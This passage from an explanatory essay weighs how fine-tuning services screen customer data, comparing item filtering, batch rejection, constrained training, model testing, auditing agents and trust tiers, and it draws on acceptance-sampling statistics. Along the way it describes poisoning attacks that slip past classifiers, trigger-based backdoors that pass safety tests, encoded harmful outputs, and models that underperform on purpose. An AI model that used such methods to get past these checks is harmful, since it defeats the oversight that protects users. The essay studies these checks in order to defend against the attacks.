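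The service already has a list of the flagged items and can remove them in seconds. If it rejects the whole dataset instead, the harmless items aren't lost for good, because the customer can clean the file and resubmit it. But customers can't easily find the flagged items themselves, as refused customers on the OpenAI and Azure forums discovered.

The argument for filtering gets weaker as the number of harmful items grows. With 50 in the dataset, filtering lets five through on average, while rejecting the whole dataset lets through almost none. A later section covers training experiments that test whether five harmful items in about 950 do any damage. If they do, the service has to weigh that damage against losing the other 950 items.

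The case for filtering is stronger when a dataset has many contributors. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes a company that collects its training examples from the public, as donated transcripts or saved chatbot conversations, and may have thousands of contributors. Under a strict batch rule, one hostile or foul-mouthed contributor can get everybody's work refused. Suspicion of the submitter, the best argument for batch rejection, also makes less sense here, because a flag on one contributor's item is weak evidence about the others. If the company records who sent what, it could drop everything from the flagged contributors, which would apply batch rejection to each person instead of to the file.

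Filtering also treats each item the same way however the customer groups the data. In the base example, a customer with 10,000 harmless items loses about 50 of them to false flags, whether they arrive in one file or in ten. Under batch rejection with a fixed limit of ten flags, the single file almost always fails, but there is about an 87 percent chance that all ten smaller files pass. Grouping doesn't change the average number of harmful items that get past a filter either, since each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. A fairer batch rule would scale its limit with the size of the dataset.

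These averages assume that the false-flag rate is low and roughly the same for everyone, but customers have reported very different rates. One participant in the image thread lost 0.5 percent, while wguo6358 put the share of wrongly flagged images at almost 80 percent, although accidental faces later turned out to explain at least some of those flags. In March 2025, Lin (2025) reported in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* that Azure was flagging most of a set of images as CAPTCHAs. When Lin resubmitted files that had trained without trouble a month earlier, Azure flagged most of those images too. A Microsoft moderator guessed that OpenAI had made its detection stricter. Hassan K's 131 supposed CAPTCHAs among engineering documents date from ten days before Lin's report, so the same change may have affected both customers.

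A filter that goes wrong on this scale would leave a small remainder that differs systematically from the customer's original data, and training on that remainder could be worse than not training at all. The limit on skips stops this from happening unnoticed. A service that filtered with no limit would have trained Lin's model on the remainder and charged for it.

### How filters score items, and how often they fail

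The discussion so far assumes that the classifier catches 90 percent of harmful items. A high catch rate matters more for filtering than for batch rejection, because each harmful item the classifier misses goes straight into training.

Researchers have tried several ways of scoring items, the simplest of which is to ask a language model to judge each one. Another is to treat harmful items as anomalies. A program learns from the text what ordinary examples look like and scores each item by how far it departs from them. This needs no definition of harm, so it could in principle catch kinds of bad data that nobody has thought to list. Furukawa and Oprea tested both approaches by mixing 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a dataset of maths problems. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model leak the questions that other contributors had supplied, but they looked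 like normal questions and answers and contained nothing offensive.

The language-model judge assessed whether each example suited the task, responded to the question, was safe, protected confidential information and respected safeguards. Furukawa and Oprea also ran three anomaly detectors on the questions, on the answers and on both together. CVDD learns a compact description of normal text, DATE learns from self-generated prediction tasks, and SIK looks for outliers among numerical summaries of the text. They set the cutoff so that the detectors flagged 2 percent of examples, the true share of poison, which a real service wouldn't know.

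CVDD applied to the answers did best, with an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of poisoned examples caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. CVDD's precision was 0.369 and its recall 0.388, so it caught about 38 poisoned examples, missed about 60 and wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary ones. Most of the other configurations caught nothing. The language-model judge caught about 4 percent of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7 percent of its flags were correct. Since 2 percent of the examples were poisoned, flagging at random would have been correct slightly more often.

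The 60 missed examples would probably have been enough for the attack to work. In a separate run on the same maths data, 50 poisoned examples led a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce 8.84 percent of the training questions nearly word for word, up from 2.38 percent.

This is a hard test, and filtering would work better for a service that only wants to stop openly harmful answers. Any competent classifier can tell an item that explains how to poison a neighbour from a maths problem. The result applies to the kind of data that Stanford's policy brief warns about, where each item looks innocent. Filtering such data makes the dataset look cleaner but gives the service little protection.

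A classifier this weak can still be useful for judging a whole dataset, but only with a rule that counts flags, which combines many weak pieces of evidence into a fairly strong one. CVDD wrongly flagged about 1.3 percent of the ordinary examples. At the same cutoff, a clean dataset of the same size would produce about 66 flags, and the poisoned one produced about 103. If flags were independent, a limit of 85 would reject about 97 percent of datasets like the poisoned one and about 1 percent of clean ones, even though the detector misses most of the individual poisoned items.

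However, the service has to know the normal false-flag rate quite precisely. A harmless customer whose unusual subject matter drew false flags at 2 percent instead of 1.3 would also produce 103 flags. False-flag rates have varied so much among OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers that a threshold this fine would probably refuse many harmless ones.

### Removing part of an item

Filtering by item is fairly crude. A customer's example might contain a long, useful answer with one dangerous sentence, and dropping the example discards the whole answer. Experiments on pretraining, the much larger first stage of training in which a model learns from general text, suggest that removing smaller pieces of text loses less of value.

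In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not, based on its context. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stayed in the text but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, they were replaced with a placeholder.

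They first trained models of 521 million parameters, using filters that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The gap was large in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in science subjects outside biology and medicine.

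Token filtering performed better than document filtering even though its classifier was less accurate, with a test F1 of 0.894 against 0.941 for the document classifier. Removing a correctly flagged document can still waste data, because a "medical" document contains plenty of text that isn't medical.

Loss masking would be easy to apply to fine-tuning. The service would keep the customer's example but not train on the flagged part of the answer. It's unclear whether this would work as well, because the aim is different. Rathi and Radford were removing knowledge, and a model that has never read about medicine can't answer medical questions. Harmful fine-tuning mostly changes a model's willingness to use knowledge it already has. If the filter masks a dangerous instruction but leaves the cheerful agreement that introduces it, the model may still learn to agree. Rathi and Radford draw a similar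 distinction when they compare their results with earlier work, which found that models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognising toxicity. They attribute their better results to having an easier task, separating familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token removal responded better to later safety training. After the researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones, the models with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused both kinds of question at similar rates.

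### Training on everything under a constraint

Some researchers do not try to separate harmful items from harmless ones. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) divide the defences that operate during fine-tuning into two groups. One group, which includes SEAL and DSS, identifies harmful examples or tokens and keeps the model from learning them. The other trains on everything but limits how far the model can move from its original safe behaviour. Their own method belongs to the second group, and they assume that the harmful and harmless examples in a customer's dataset cannot be separated.

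Liu and colleagues' method relies on the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some heads concentrate more strongly on a single position when the model processes harmful answers than when it processes refusals. They found that the number of such heads rises with the share of harmful training data, and their method constrains training by penalising this pattern. In tests on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, harmful scores were on average 8.44 percent lower than with DSS, which picks out harmful data, and accuracy on the customer's task was comparable.

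A more direct approach is to constrain the model's safe answers themselves. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start from a set of 5,000 prompts with safe answers. During training, they check how much less likely the model has become to give each safe answer than it was at the start. If Δᵢ is that drop for answer i, measured in log-probability, the constraint is

(number of safe answers with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α,

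where n is the number of safe answers, τ is the largest tolerable drop and α is the share of answers allowed to exceed it. They used τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Earlier methods limited the average drop, which can stay small while a few answers deteriorate badly. Limiting the number of bad cases is closer to an acceptance number, except that it counts the model's failures instead of the customer's items.

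A count changes in jumps, so the training process can't use it to determine which way to adjust the model. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a continuous estimate that is never lower than the true share. At each training step, the program computes the ordinary update from the customer's data, without anyone deciding which examples are harmful. If the update meets the constraint, the program applies it unchanged. Otherwise, the program makes the smallest correction needed to meet the constraint.

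The test used datasets of 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The model then responded to 700 new harmful prompts, and the harmful score is the share of those responses that a classifier judged harmful. These results are for Qwen-3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems.

| | Reviews: harmful score | Reviews: accuracy | Maths: harmful score | Maths: accuracy |
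|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On film reviews, the constraint kept the model as safe as before and lowered its accuracy by less than two points, but the model was already good at judging reviews and had little to learn. On mathematics, where it had a lot to learn, the constraint held the harmful score down but prevented most of the improvement. No other defence in the comparison came near the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning while keeping harm at the original level.

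A customer who paid for a maths tutor could reasonably complain that the model is much worse than the data could have made it. The service used every example, so there would be no list of skipped items to explain why. Filtering might have preserved more of the accuracy, since a good filter would have left about 500 clean maths problems for unrestricted training. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have, because it compared the constraint only with other methods that train on the full mixture.

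The constraint also can't make a model safer than it was at the start. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 78.6 percent before fine-tuning on the reviews. After fine-tuning, the score was 77.6 percent with the constraint and 91.0 percent without it. The experiment's preliminary safety training had already raised the score from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. The service also needs its own set of safe answers, and the basic version of the method roughly doubles the time each training step takes.

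A service could also filter the items it recognises as harmful and constrain training on the rest. The closest evidence is a run in which 5 percent of the examples were harmful, the same share as in the base example before filtering. On film reviews, Qwen-3.5-4B had a harmful score of 31.1 percent with the constraint and 42.5 percent without it. The constraint also lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 96.2 percent.

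## The case for judging the trained model or the customer

The argument is that any harm depends on how the model a fine-tuning service hosts behaves and who uses it. If so, neither the individual items nor the number of flags should decide whether a job goes ahead, because the data doesn't reliably show how safe the model will be. For example, a company can train a useful and harmless classifier on 500 violent posts. Other customers upload ordinary questions and answers and get a model that is less safe than the one they started with.

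Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general collections of questions and answers, using versions that omit anything related to safety. They sent the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially for every pairing of model and dataset. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the share rose much less. This suggests that the damage depends on how much the training answers differ from what the model would have written.

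A harm classifier doesn't measure that difference. When a dataset contains no harmful items, a filter has nothing to remove and the service has no good reason to reject the whole dataset, so it will notice the problem only if it tests the finished model.

### Testing a sample of answers

OpenAI's 13-category check is named "refusals_v3" in a job log that a customer posted in February 2026, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The name suggests that the check consists of requests the model should refuse. If a model fails, OpenAI refers the customer to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, for rules and examples that may suggest additional training data. This helps a customer whose harmless data weakened the model, because that customer has no bad items to delete.

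Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model, as it does when testing base models, and scores the replies for the same four types of harm it looks for in the data. If the rate of harmful replies is too high, Microsoft blocks deployment and tells the customer which types were responsible. In the safety evaluations that Microsoft offers for customers' own applications, one GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts and another labels the replies on a scale from very low to high risk. The check on fine-tuned models probably works similarly, because it uses Azure's built-in safety metrics.

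Both checks are acceptance sampling plans applied to a model's answers, but neither company's documentation gives the sample size or the number of failures allowed. Suppose OpenAI tested 52 answers in each category and allowed three failures, as in NIST's example plan. A model that gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time in every category would have a 74 percent chance of passing any one category, but only about a 2 percent chance of passing all 13. A model that gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time in one category and never in the others would have a 22 percent chance of passing all 13. With separate limits, a model that has become worse at everything is therefore much less likely to pass than one that has become worse on a single subject.

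The service can fix that by testing more answers. With 520 answers in a category and a limit of 30 failures, the model with a 10 percent failure rate would pass less than one time in a thousand, and a model with a 1 percent rate would still almost always pass.

However, a larger sample helps only if the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. A backdoored model gives harmful answers only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger isn't in the test, the model can pass whether the test has 52 questions or 520.

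### An auditor that reads the data and questions the model

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models by repeating attacks from the research literature. The public Moderation API raised no flags for most of these attacks. Many of the models looked fairly safe on a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, and gave harmful answers at a high rate only when the researchers adapted the prompts to what each model had learned.

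To adapt a test like this, someone has to look at the training data. Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) instructed to investigate a fine-tuning job and score its risk from 0 to 10. The agent could read individual training examples or summaries of the whole dataset, and could prompt both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It could also write short programs and run the 330 harmful prompts, either unchanged or altered to fit a pattern it had found in the data. It typically read some examples, identified a possible problem, and sent the same prompt to both models to see whether fine-tuning had changed the answer.

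For comparison, the researchers included five benign models, among them one trained on general instructions, one on protein data and one on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covers more than 1,400 audits. An audit counted as a detection if its score reached a cutoff. The table gives the share of harmful-model audits that counted as detections, first with a cutoff that no benign-model audit reached, and then with one that 1 percent of benign-model audits reached.

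| What the agent could use | Detected, no false positives | Detected, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful prompts | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

An agent that could only question the models caught almost nothing, and one that saw only the dataset did slightly better than one that had only the standard prompts. Agents did best when they used the data to decide how to test the model. This is a problem for judging the trained model without looking at the data, because the auditor needed the data to find out how the model behaved.

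With all its tools, the agent caught every kind of tampering at least some of the time. It often gave its highest scores to the backdoored model, possibly because Claude's training data described such models. It also caught models that had learned to exchange encoded harmful content, which ordinary safety tests miss. In one dataset only 1 percent of the examples were adversarial, and the agent found them mainly through summaries of the whole file. It had the least success with a model trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, which contained no sign of harm.

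The 56.2 percent detection rate is based on 90 of 160 audits. The 1 percent false-positive rate is much less certain because it reflects a single audit out of 100, covering only five benign models. Raising the cutoff to exclude that audit would reduce the detection rate to 6.2 percent. A service with thousands of customers would see many kinds of harmless data that these five models don't represent, so it couldn't count on either rate.

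Combining audits made the result more stable. In another experiment, a lead agent read the reports from ten separate audits, investigated further and gave a final score. Using only the dataset and questions to the models, it detected 49.4 percent of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6 percent for a single audit using the same tools. Each single audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a lead agent would probably cost about a tenth as much as the training.

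Some of the false positives are debatable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither coherent nor very helpful. Another benign model had learned to write insecure code for teaching, which could also help someone looking for exploits. Egler and colleagues count high scores for these models as errors because the customer meant no harm. A service that judges only the model's behaviour would have to count at least some of those scores as correct, and would then refuse customers who had done nothing wrong.

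Claude Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, so an auditor built on a current model would probably catch more. It might also raise more false alarms, since a sufficiently skilled auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model. Egler and colleagues didn't use the larger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. Newer models with strict safeguards could have the same problem.

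### Judging a model without its dataset

Other researchers have tried to find out what a model has learned without looking at the training data. This could suit a service like Tinker, which may never hold a complete file. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned several hundred copies of a model to have known habits, some harmful and some harmless. They then trained one small add-on that makes any of these copies describe its habit when asked. The add-on also works on copies of the model that someone else has fine-tuned.

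In one test, Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code. A program condensed each model's descriptions into five guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8 percent of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run. The add-on's training had included nothing like this form of tampering.

This figure looks similar to the auditing agent's 56.2 percent, but it has no matching false-positive rate, and Shenoy and colleagues name false positives as a limitation. When a model has none of the habits from the training set, the add-on tends to produce a false description of one. With the add-on, 33 percent of answers from two models that deliberately underperform on tests mentioned this behaviour, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from models with other faults. A service could use these descriptions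 to decide what to test next, but they are too unreliable to justify a refusal.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original version. It tested more than 200 models for biased content planted in their answers to a particular task, and got few false positives on clean models. However, the method can mistake words learned from legitimate training for planted content unless the auditor knows which tasks the customer trained the model on, so it too works better when the service knows something about the data.

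### Scores that change between runs

Test results also depend partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues evaluated 150 checkpoints, repeating each training run five times with the same data and settings but a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, one Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests and another 82 percent, a difference of about 40 answers out of 440. Scores also varied when the same model was tested several times, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

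Both of those Llama models would fail any sensible limit, whatever the seed. The seed matters for models close to the limit, and honest customers may well have such models, because harmless data can make a model less safe. These customers could be refused one day and accepted the next without having changed anything.

The variation is easier to see in individual answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random word choice is). Each model gave both refusals and partial or full answers to between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, judging a single answer gave the same verdict as repeated sampling 92.5 percent of the time. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and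 ten when combining results across temperatures.

Counting failures over many prompts is less sensitive to this variation than judging one prompt, because some of the changes cancel out. They cancel out less in a small category full of borderline requests. Llama's answers varied by far the most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all on self-harm requests. A service could therefore take more samples in the unstable categories and fewer in the others. Testing at temperature zero would also give steadier results, but customers can run their models at higher temperatures.

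Changes to the check itself can affect the result more than chance does. In the October 2025 thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model had failed OpenAI's evaluation, although an earlier one trained with the same dataset, seed and settings had passed. The dataset contained requests for data analysis and plans for carrying them out. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying.

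The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where several customers reported that the evaluation crashed before reaching a verdict, so one fault may have caused both problems. The February 2026 job also ended without a verdict. Training had finished, but the evaluation failed three times with an internal error, and OpenAI marked the job as failed. Holding back a model that hasn't passed is the safe choice, but a fault in the check then blocks harmless models along with harmful ones.

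### Refusing after training

By the time a model fails its evaluation, the service has already paid to train it. Microsoft doesn't charge customers for a training run if the model fails, and OpenAI's support told a customer who complained in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI hadn't charged for the refused job either. This is fair to customers, but it leaves the provider with the cost. Screening the data beforehand is much cheaper, so a service has a good reason to do it even if it trusts its model test more.

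A late refusal also gives the customer less information about the cause. When Azure's data check reports "violence", the customer can look for violent items. If the model's replies are violent, the cause may be a few items on another subject, or the general effect of fine-tuning that Fraser and colleagues observed. In the second case, the customer could search the dataset for days without finding anything wrong.

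### Trust tiers

A service can also decide based on who the customer is. The same thousand questions about poisons are less suspicious from a poison-control line than from an anonymous account, and neither a classifier nor a test of the trained model can distinguish the two cases.

OpenAI has made exceptions on this basis. Its image rule excludes pictures of people, but an employee said in wguo6358's thread in late 2024 that customers at a "high enough trust tier" could train on them. The company reviewed what each customer wanted to do. These exceptions allow uses that a general rule can't, such as training a model to recognise happy and sad faces, which customers in the thread had just concluded was impossible.

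Reviewing the customer can also correct for a classifier that performs badly on a particular subject. In the example of clustered errors, a poison-control line had a false-flag rate of 0.032, so a harmless dataset of 1,000 items would draw 32 flags on average and almost never pass a limit of ten. If the service had reviewed this customer and raised the limit to 45, about 99 percent of its harmless datasets would pass. But the higher limit would also weaken protection, because a dataset from this customer with ten harmful items would pass about 80 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent for an ordinary customer under the original limit. The service would be relying on the review to make such a dataset unlikely.

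A review can establish that a customer is a real organisation with a sensible purpose, but it does little to identify accidental risks. A hospital may upload scraped data that nobody has read, and its model may become less safe even if every item is harmless, so a trusted customer's model still needs testing. A single review also goes out of date, although the service could update it by counting flags over the account's history.

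People often object that vetting favours established firms. Some customers in the thread apparently suspected OpenAI of selling exemptions, since the employee returned to say that the company reviewed partners "big and small" and that nobody could get past the rule by paying more. OpenAI may well have kept to that, but a new company still has no track record to show a reviewer.

Microsoft's rules strengthen the objection. Any customer can adjust the severity thresholds of a deployed model's content filters, but only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to turn the filters off. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, only invited customers can train GPT-5 this way, and anyone interested should contact their account team. A university lab or a two-person startup is unlikely to have one, however careful it is with its data. Ayala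 found that even approval to change the filters doesn't apply to the training check.

Reviewing customers takes staff time, and a small customer's application may take as long to assess as a large one's. A service that wants to limit costs therefore has a reason to review its biggest customers first, even if it never sells an exemption.

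## Whether flagged items say anything about the unflagged ones

A service that rejects a whole dataset turns away hundreds of unflagged items because of a few flagged ones, which makes sense only if the flags are evidence about the rest of the data. If they are strong evidence, a service that drops only the flagged items and trains on the rest is trusting the rest too much. Factory inspectors had the same problem with the pieces they hadn't sampled, and in 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood worked out when a sample provides evidence about those pieces.

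### Mood's result

Suppose a machine makes each piece defective with the same probability p, whatever happened to the other pieces. Mood proved that the number of defects in a sample is then independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, goes through the algebra. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. A lot of N pieces contains M defects with probability

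P(M) = C(N, M) · p^M · (1 − p)^(N − M).

An inspector draws n pieces at random and finds r defects, which leaves s = M − r in the remainder. For a given M, the probability of this is

P(r | M) = C(n, r) · C(N − n, s) / C(N, M).

When we multiply the two, C(N, M) cancels and the rest splits into two factors:

P(r and s) = [C(n, r) · p^r · (1 − p)^(n − r)] × [C(N − n, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(N − n − s)].

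The joint probability of the two counts is the product of one factor that involves only the sample and another that involves only the remainder, so the counts are independent. An inspector who finds five defects in the sample should therefore expect the same number in the remainder as an inspector who finds none.

Suppose each piece a machine makes has a 4 percent chance of being defective, and an inspector tests 5 pieces from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any of them is bad. The inspector rejects 18.5 percent of the lots, but the accepted lots are still 3.6 percent defective on average. The 45 untested pieces are 4 percent defective on average whether the lot is accepted or rejected, so accepted lots are better only because their 5 tested pieces are all good.

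Barnett was replying to Allison and Ude, who had concluded in the magazine *Quality Australia* that a sample contains no information about its lot. It does contain some, because the sample is part of the lot, and the correlation between the defect counts in the sample and the lot is the square root of n/N. Mood's result is about the remainder, and Barnett agrees with Mood that it makes no sense to decide whether to inspect the remainder by counting defects in the sample.

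All this depends on p being the same for every lot. Case and Keats, two industrial engineers, compared five assumptions about how the number of defects varies from lot to lot, and found sampling useless under the binomial assumption, which is Mood's case. If some lots come from a good machine and others from a worn one, a defect in the sample makes it more likely that the lot came from the worn machine, so the inspector should expect more defects in the remainder. If the inspector instead knows that a lot contains exactly 20 defects, each one found in the sample leaves one fewer in the remainder.

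Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, describe the variation in defect rates with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). After an inspector finds y defects in a sample of n, the expected defect rate in the remainder is

(a + y) / (a + b + n).

Suppose lots average 1 percent defective and a sample of 100 items contains 5 defects. With a = 1 and b = 99, individual lots commonly have anywhere from almost no defects to 3 percent, so the sample is strong evidence about the remaining items and raises their expected defect rate to 3 percent. With a = 100 and b = 9,900, nearly all lots are within a few tenths of a percentage point of 1 percent, so the same sample is almost no evidence about the remaining items and raises their expected rate only to 1.04 percent.

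Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*, give an example with much greater variation. They study tests that destroy the sample, so only the remainder matters, as it does to a service that has removed the flagged items. Under one plan from an international standard, an inspector tests 50 pieces from a lot of 90 and accepts the lot if all 50 are good. If every possible number of defects was equally likely beforehand, the remaining 40 pieces of an accepted lot still have a 44 percent chance of containing at least one defect, which exceeds the 10 percent limit they want. The clean sample is still very informative, because the chance was 98 percent before the test, whereas in Mood's case a clean sample would not have changed the chance.

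### The same result with a fallible classifier

A fine-tuning service reads every item, so it has no uninspected remainder. It does have unflagged items, and some of those may be harmful ones that the classifier missed. Suppose each item in every dataset is harmful with the same probability p, and the classifier has a catch rate d and a false-flag rate f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unflagged item is harmful is

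p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The number of flags on other items doesn't appear in this formula. Take d = 0.9 and f = 0.005, as in the base example, and p = 0.0002, an average of one harmful item in every five datasets of 1,000. An unflagged item is then harmful about once in 50,000. A dataset with 5 flags has 995 unflagged items and one with 20 flags has 980, and in both cases the unflagged items include an average of 0.020 harmful ones. A service in this position has no reason to reject the second dataset while training on the first.

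But chance would produce a dataset with 20 flags only about once in two million submissions. A service that saw several such datasets in a month should conclude that its datasets don't all have the same rates. A service can therefore check Mood's assumption against its own records.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician best known for his work on quality in manufacturing, went further and argued that for a stable process there is no point in sampling to decide what to inspect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing if the average defect rate is below k₁/k₂ and everything if it is above, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one.

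In Deming's example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate was 1 percent. Only 0.015 percent were bad, yet the company tested them all, wasting almost 30 cents per circuit and nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, twice the break-even rate, so the store did best by checking all of them.

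Deming's rule works for the same reason as Mood's result. Inspecting a part costs k₁ and saves p·k₂ on average, and if p is the same for every part, earlier inspections can't change that comparison. So if one part is worth inspecting, all of them are. Running a classifier on an item costs almost nothing, so the rule supports screening every item, as services already do.

The same reasoning applies to discarding unflagged items. At the rates above, about one in 50,000 unflagged items is harmful, so discarding one is worthwhile only if training on a harmful item does about 50,000 times as much damage as losing a harmless one. If that is true of one unflagged item, it is true of every unflagged item in every dataset, however many flags the dataset has. A service would therefore have to refuse everyone or no one, and an acceptance number would serve no purpose.

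The main objection to Deming's rule is that it assumes the items are independent and the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each item. The rule still holds if the inspector makes mistakes, as long as those are independent too. But if inspecting one item changes what we should expect of later ones, the inspection has value beyond that item, and the best policy may be to inspect some items and then decide about the rest. The same goes for costs that don't add up item by item. Twenty harmful items together might do much more than twenty times the damage of one, which the next section examines.

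Deming required a company that stops inspecting to keep checking enough material to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology at a manufacturer, says a critical assumption of the rule is that no batch arrives from a process that has gone out of control. In several of the manufacturing cases Papadakis analysed, the process never became good enough for the company to stop inspecting every item.

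A fine-tuning service's datasets are very unlikely to all have the same rate of harmful items, because they come from hospitals, hobbyists, people who scrape forums and occasionally criminals. The flagged items in a dataset should therefore carry at least some information about the unflagged ones. How much they carry depends on how the harmful items are distributed.

### When a few datasets hold all the harmful items

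This example uses the base example's classifier and the same overall number of harmful items, but concentrates those items in a few datasets. One dataset in 100 contains 20 harmful items among its 1,000, and the other 99 contain none. The classifier flags x items in a dataset, and the service wants to know the probability that the dataset is one of those containing harmful items.

The producer's and consumer's risks can't answer this alone, because they apply to a dataset of known quality. Göb and colleagues call such risks useful for designing an inspection plan but "operationally useless" during an inspection. With 1 percent of datasets harmful, Bayes' rule gives

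P(harmful | x) = 0.01 · P(x | harmful) / [0.01 · P(x | harmful) + 0.99 · P(x | harmless)].

For a harmless dataset, the number of flags is Binomial(1000, 0.005), with an average of 5. For a harmful one, it is Binomial(20, 0.9) + Binomial(980, 0.005), with an average of 22.9.

When x = 15, a harmless dataset draws exactly 15 flags with probability 0.000151. The three most likely ways for a harmful dataset to draw 15 are 14 correct flags and 1 false one (0.000321), 15 correct and none false (0.000235), and 13 correct and 2 false (0.000176). Including the less likely combinations, the total is 0.000794, so 15 flags are 5.3 times as likely from a harmful dataset as from a harmless one. But harmless datasets are 99 times as common, so the odds that a dataset with 15 flags is harmful are 5.3 to 99, a probability of 5.1 percent.

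The table shows the same calculation for a million submissions, 10,000 of them harmful. The last column gives the average number of harmful items left after the service removes the flagged ones.

| Flags | Harmless datasets with this count | Harmful datasets with this count | Probability that the dataset is harmful | Harmful items left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 174,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
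| 10 | 17,800 | under 0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 149 | 8 | 5.1% | 0.3 |
| 16 | 46 | 30 | 39% | 2.1 |
| 17 | 13 | 92 | 87% | 4.0 |
| 18 | 4 | 236 | 98.5% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 870 | 99.97% | 2.8 |

When every dataset had the same harm rate, datasets with 5 flags and datasets with 20 both had an average of 0.02 harmful items left among the unflagged ones. When the harmful items are concentrated in a few datasets, a dataset with 5 flags has practically none left, and one with 20 has almost three, or about one in every 350 unflagged items. The average over all submissions is still 0.02, but the number of flags now helps predict how many harmful items remain in a dataset. This gives a service a reason to treat a dataset with 20 flags differently from one with 5.

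The last column falls again after 17 because the example gives every harmful dataset exactly 20 harmful items. Once the service is nearly sure that a dataset is harmful, more flags mean that the classifier probably missed fewer items, as with the lot known to contain 20 defects. If the number of harmful items varied widely among harmful datasets, more flags would usually mean more misses.

The result depends little on how common harmful datasets are. Between 15 and 18 flags, each additional flag multiplies the odds that a dataset is harmful roughly tenfold. If only one submission in 1,000 were harmful, a dataset with 17 flags would have a 40 percent probability of being harmful, about the same as one with 16 flags in the table. A service whose estimate of how common harmful datasets are is wrong by a factor of ten will therefore set its limit about one flag too high or too low.

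### Flags that follow the topic

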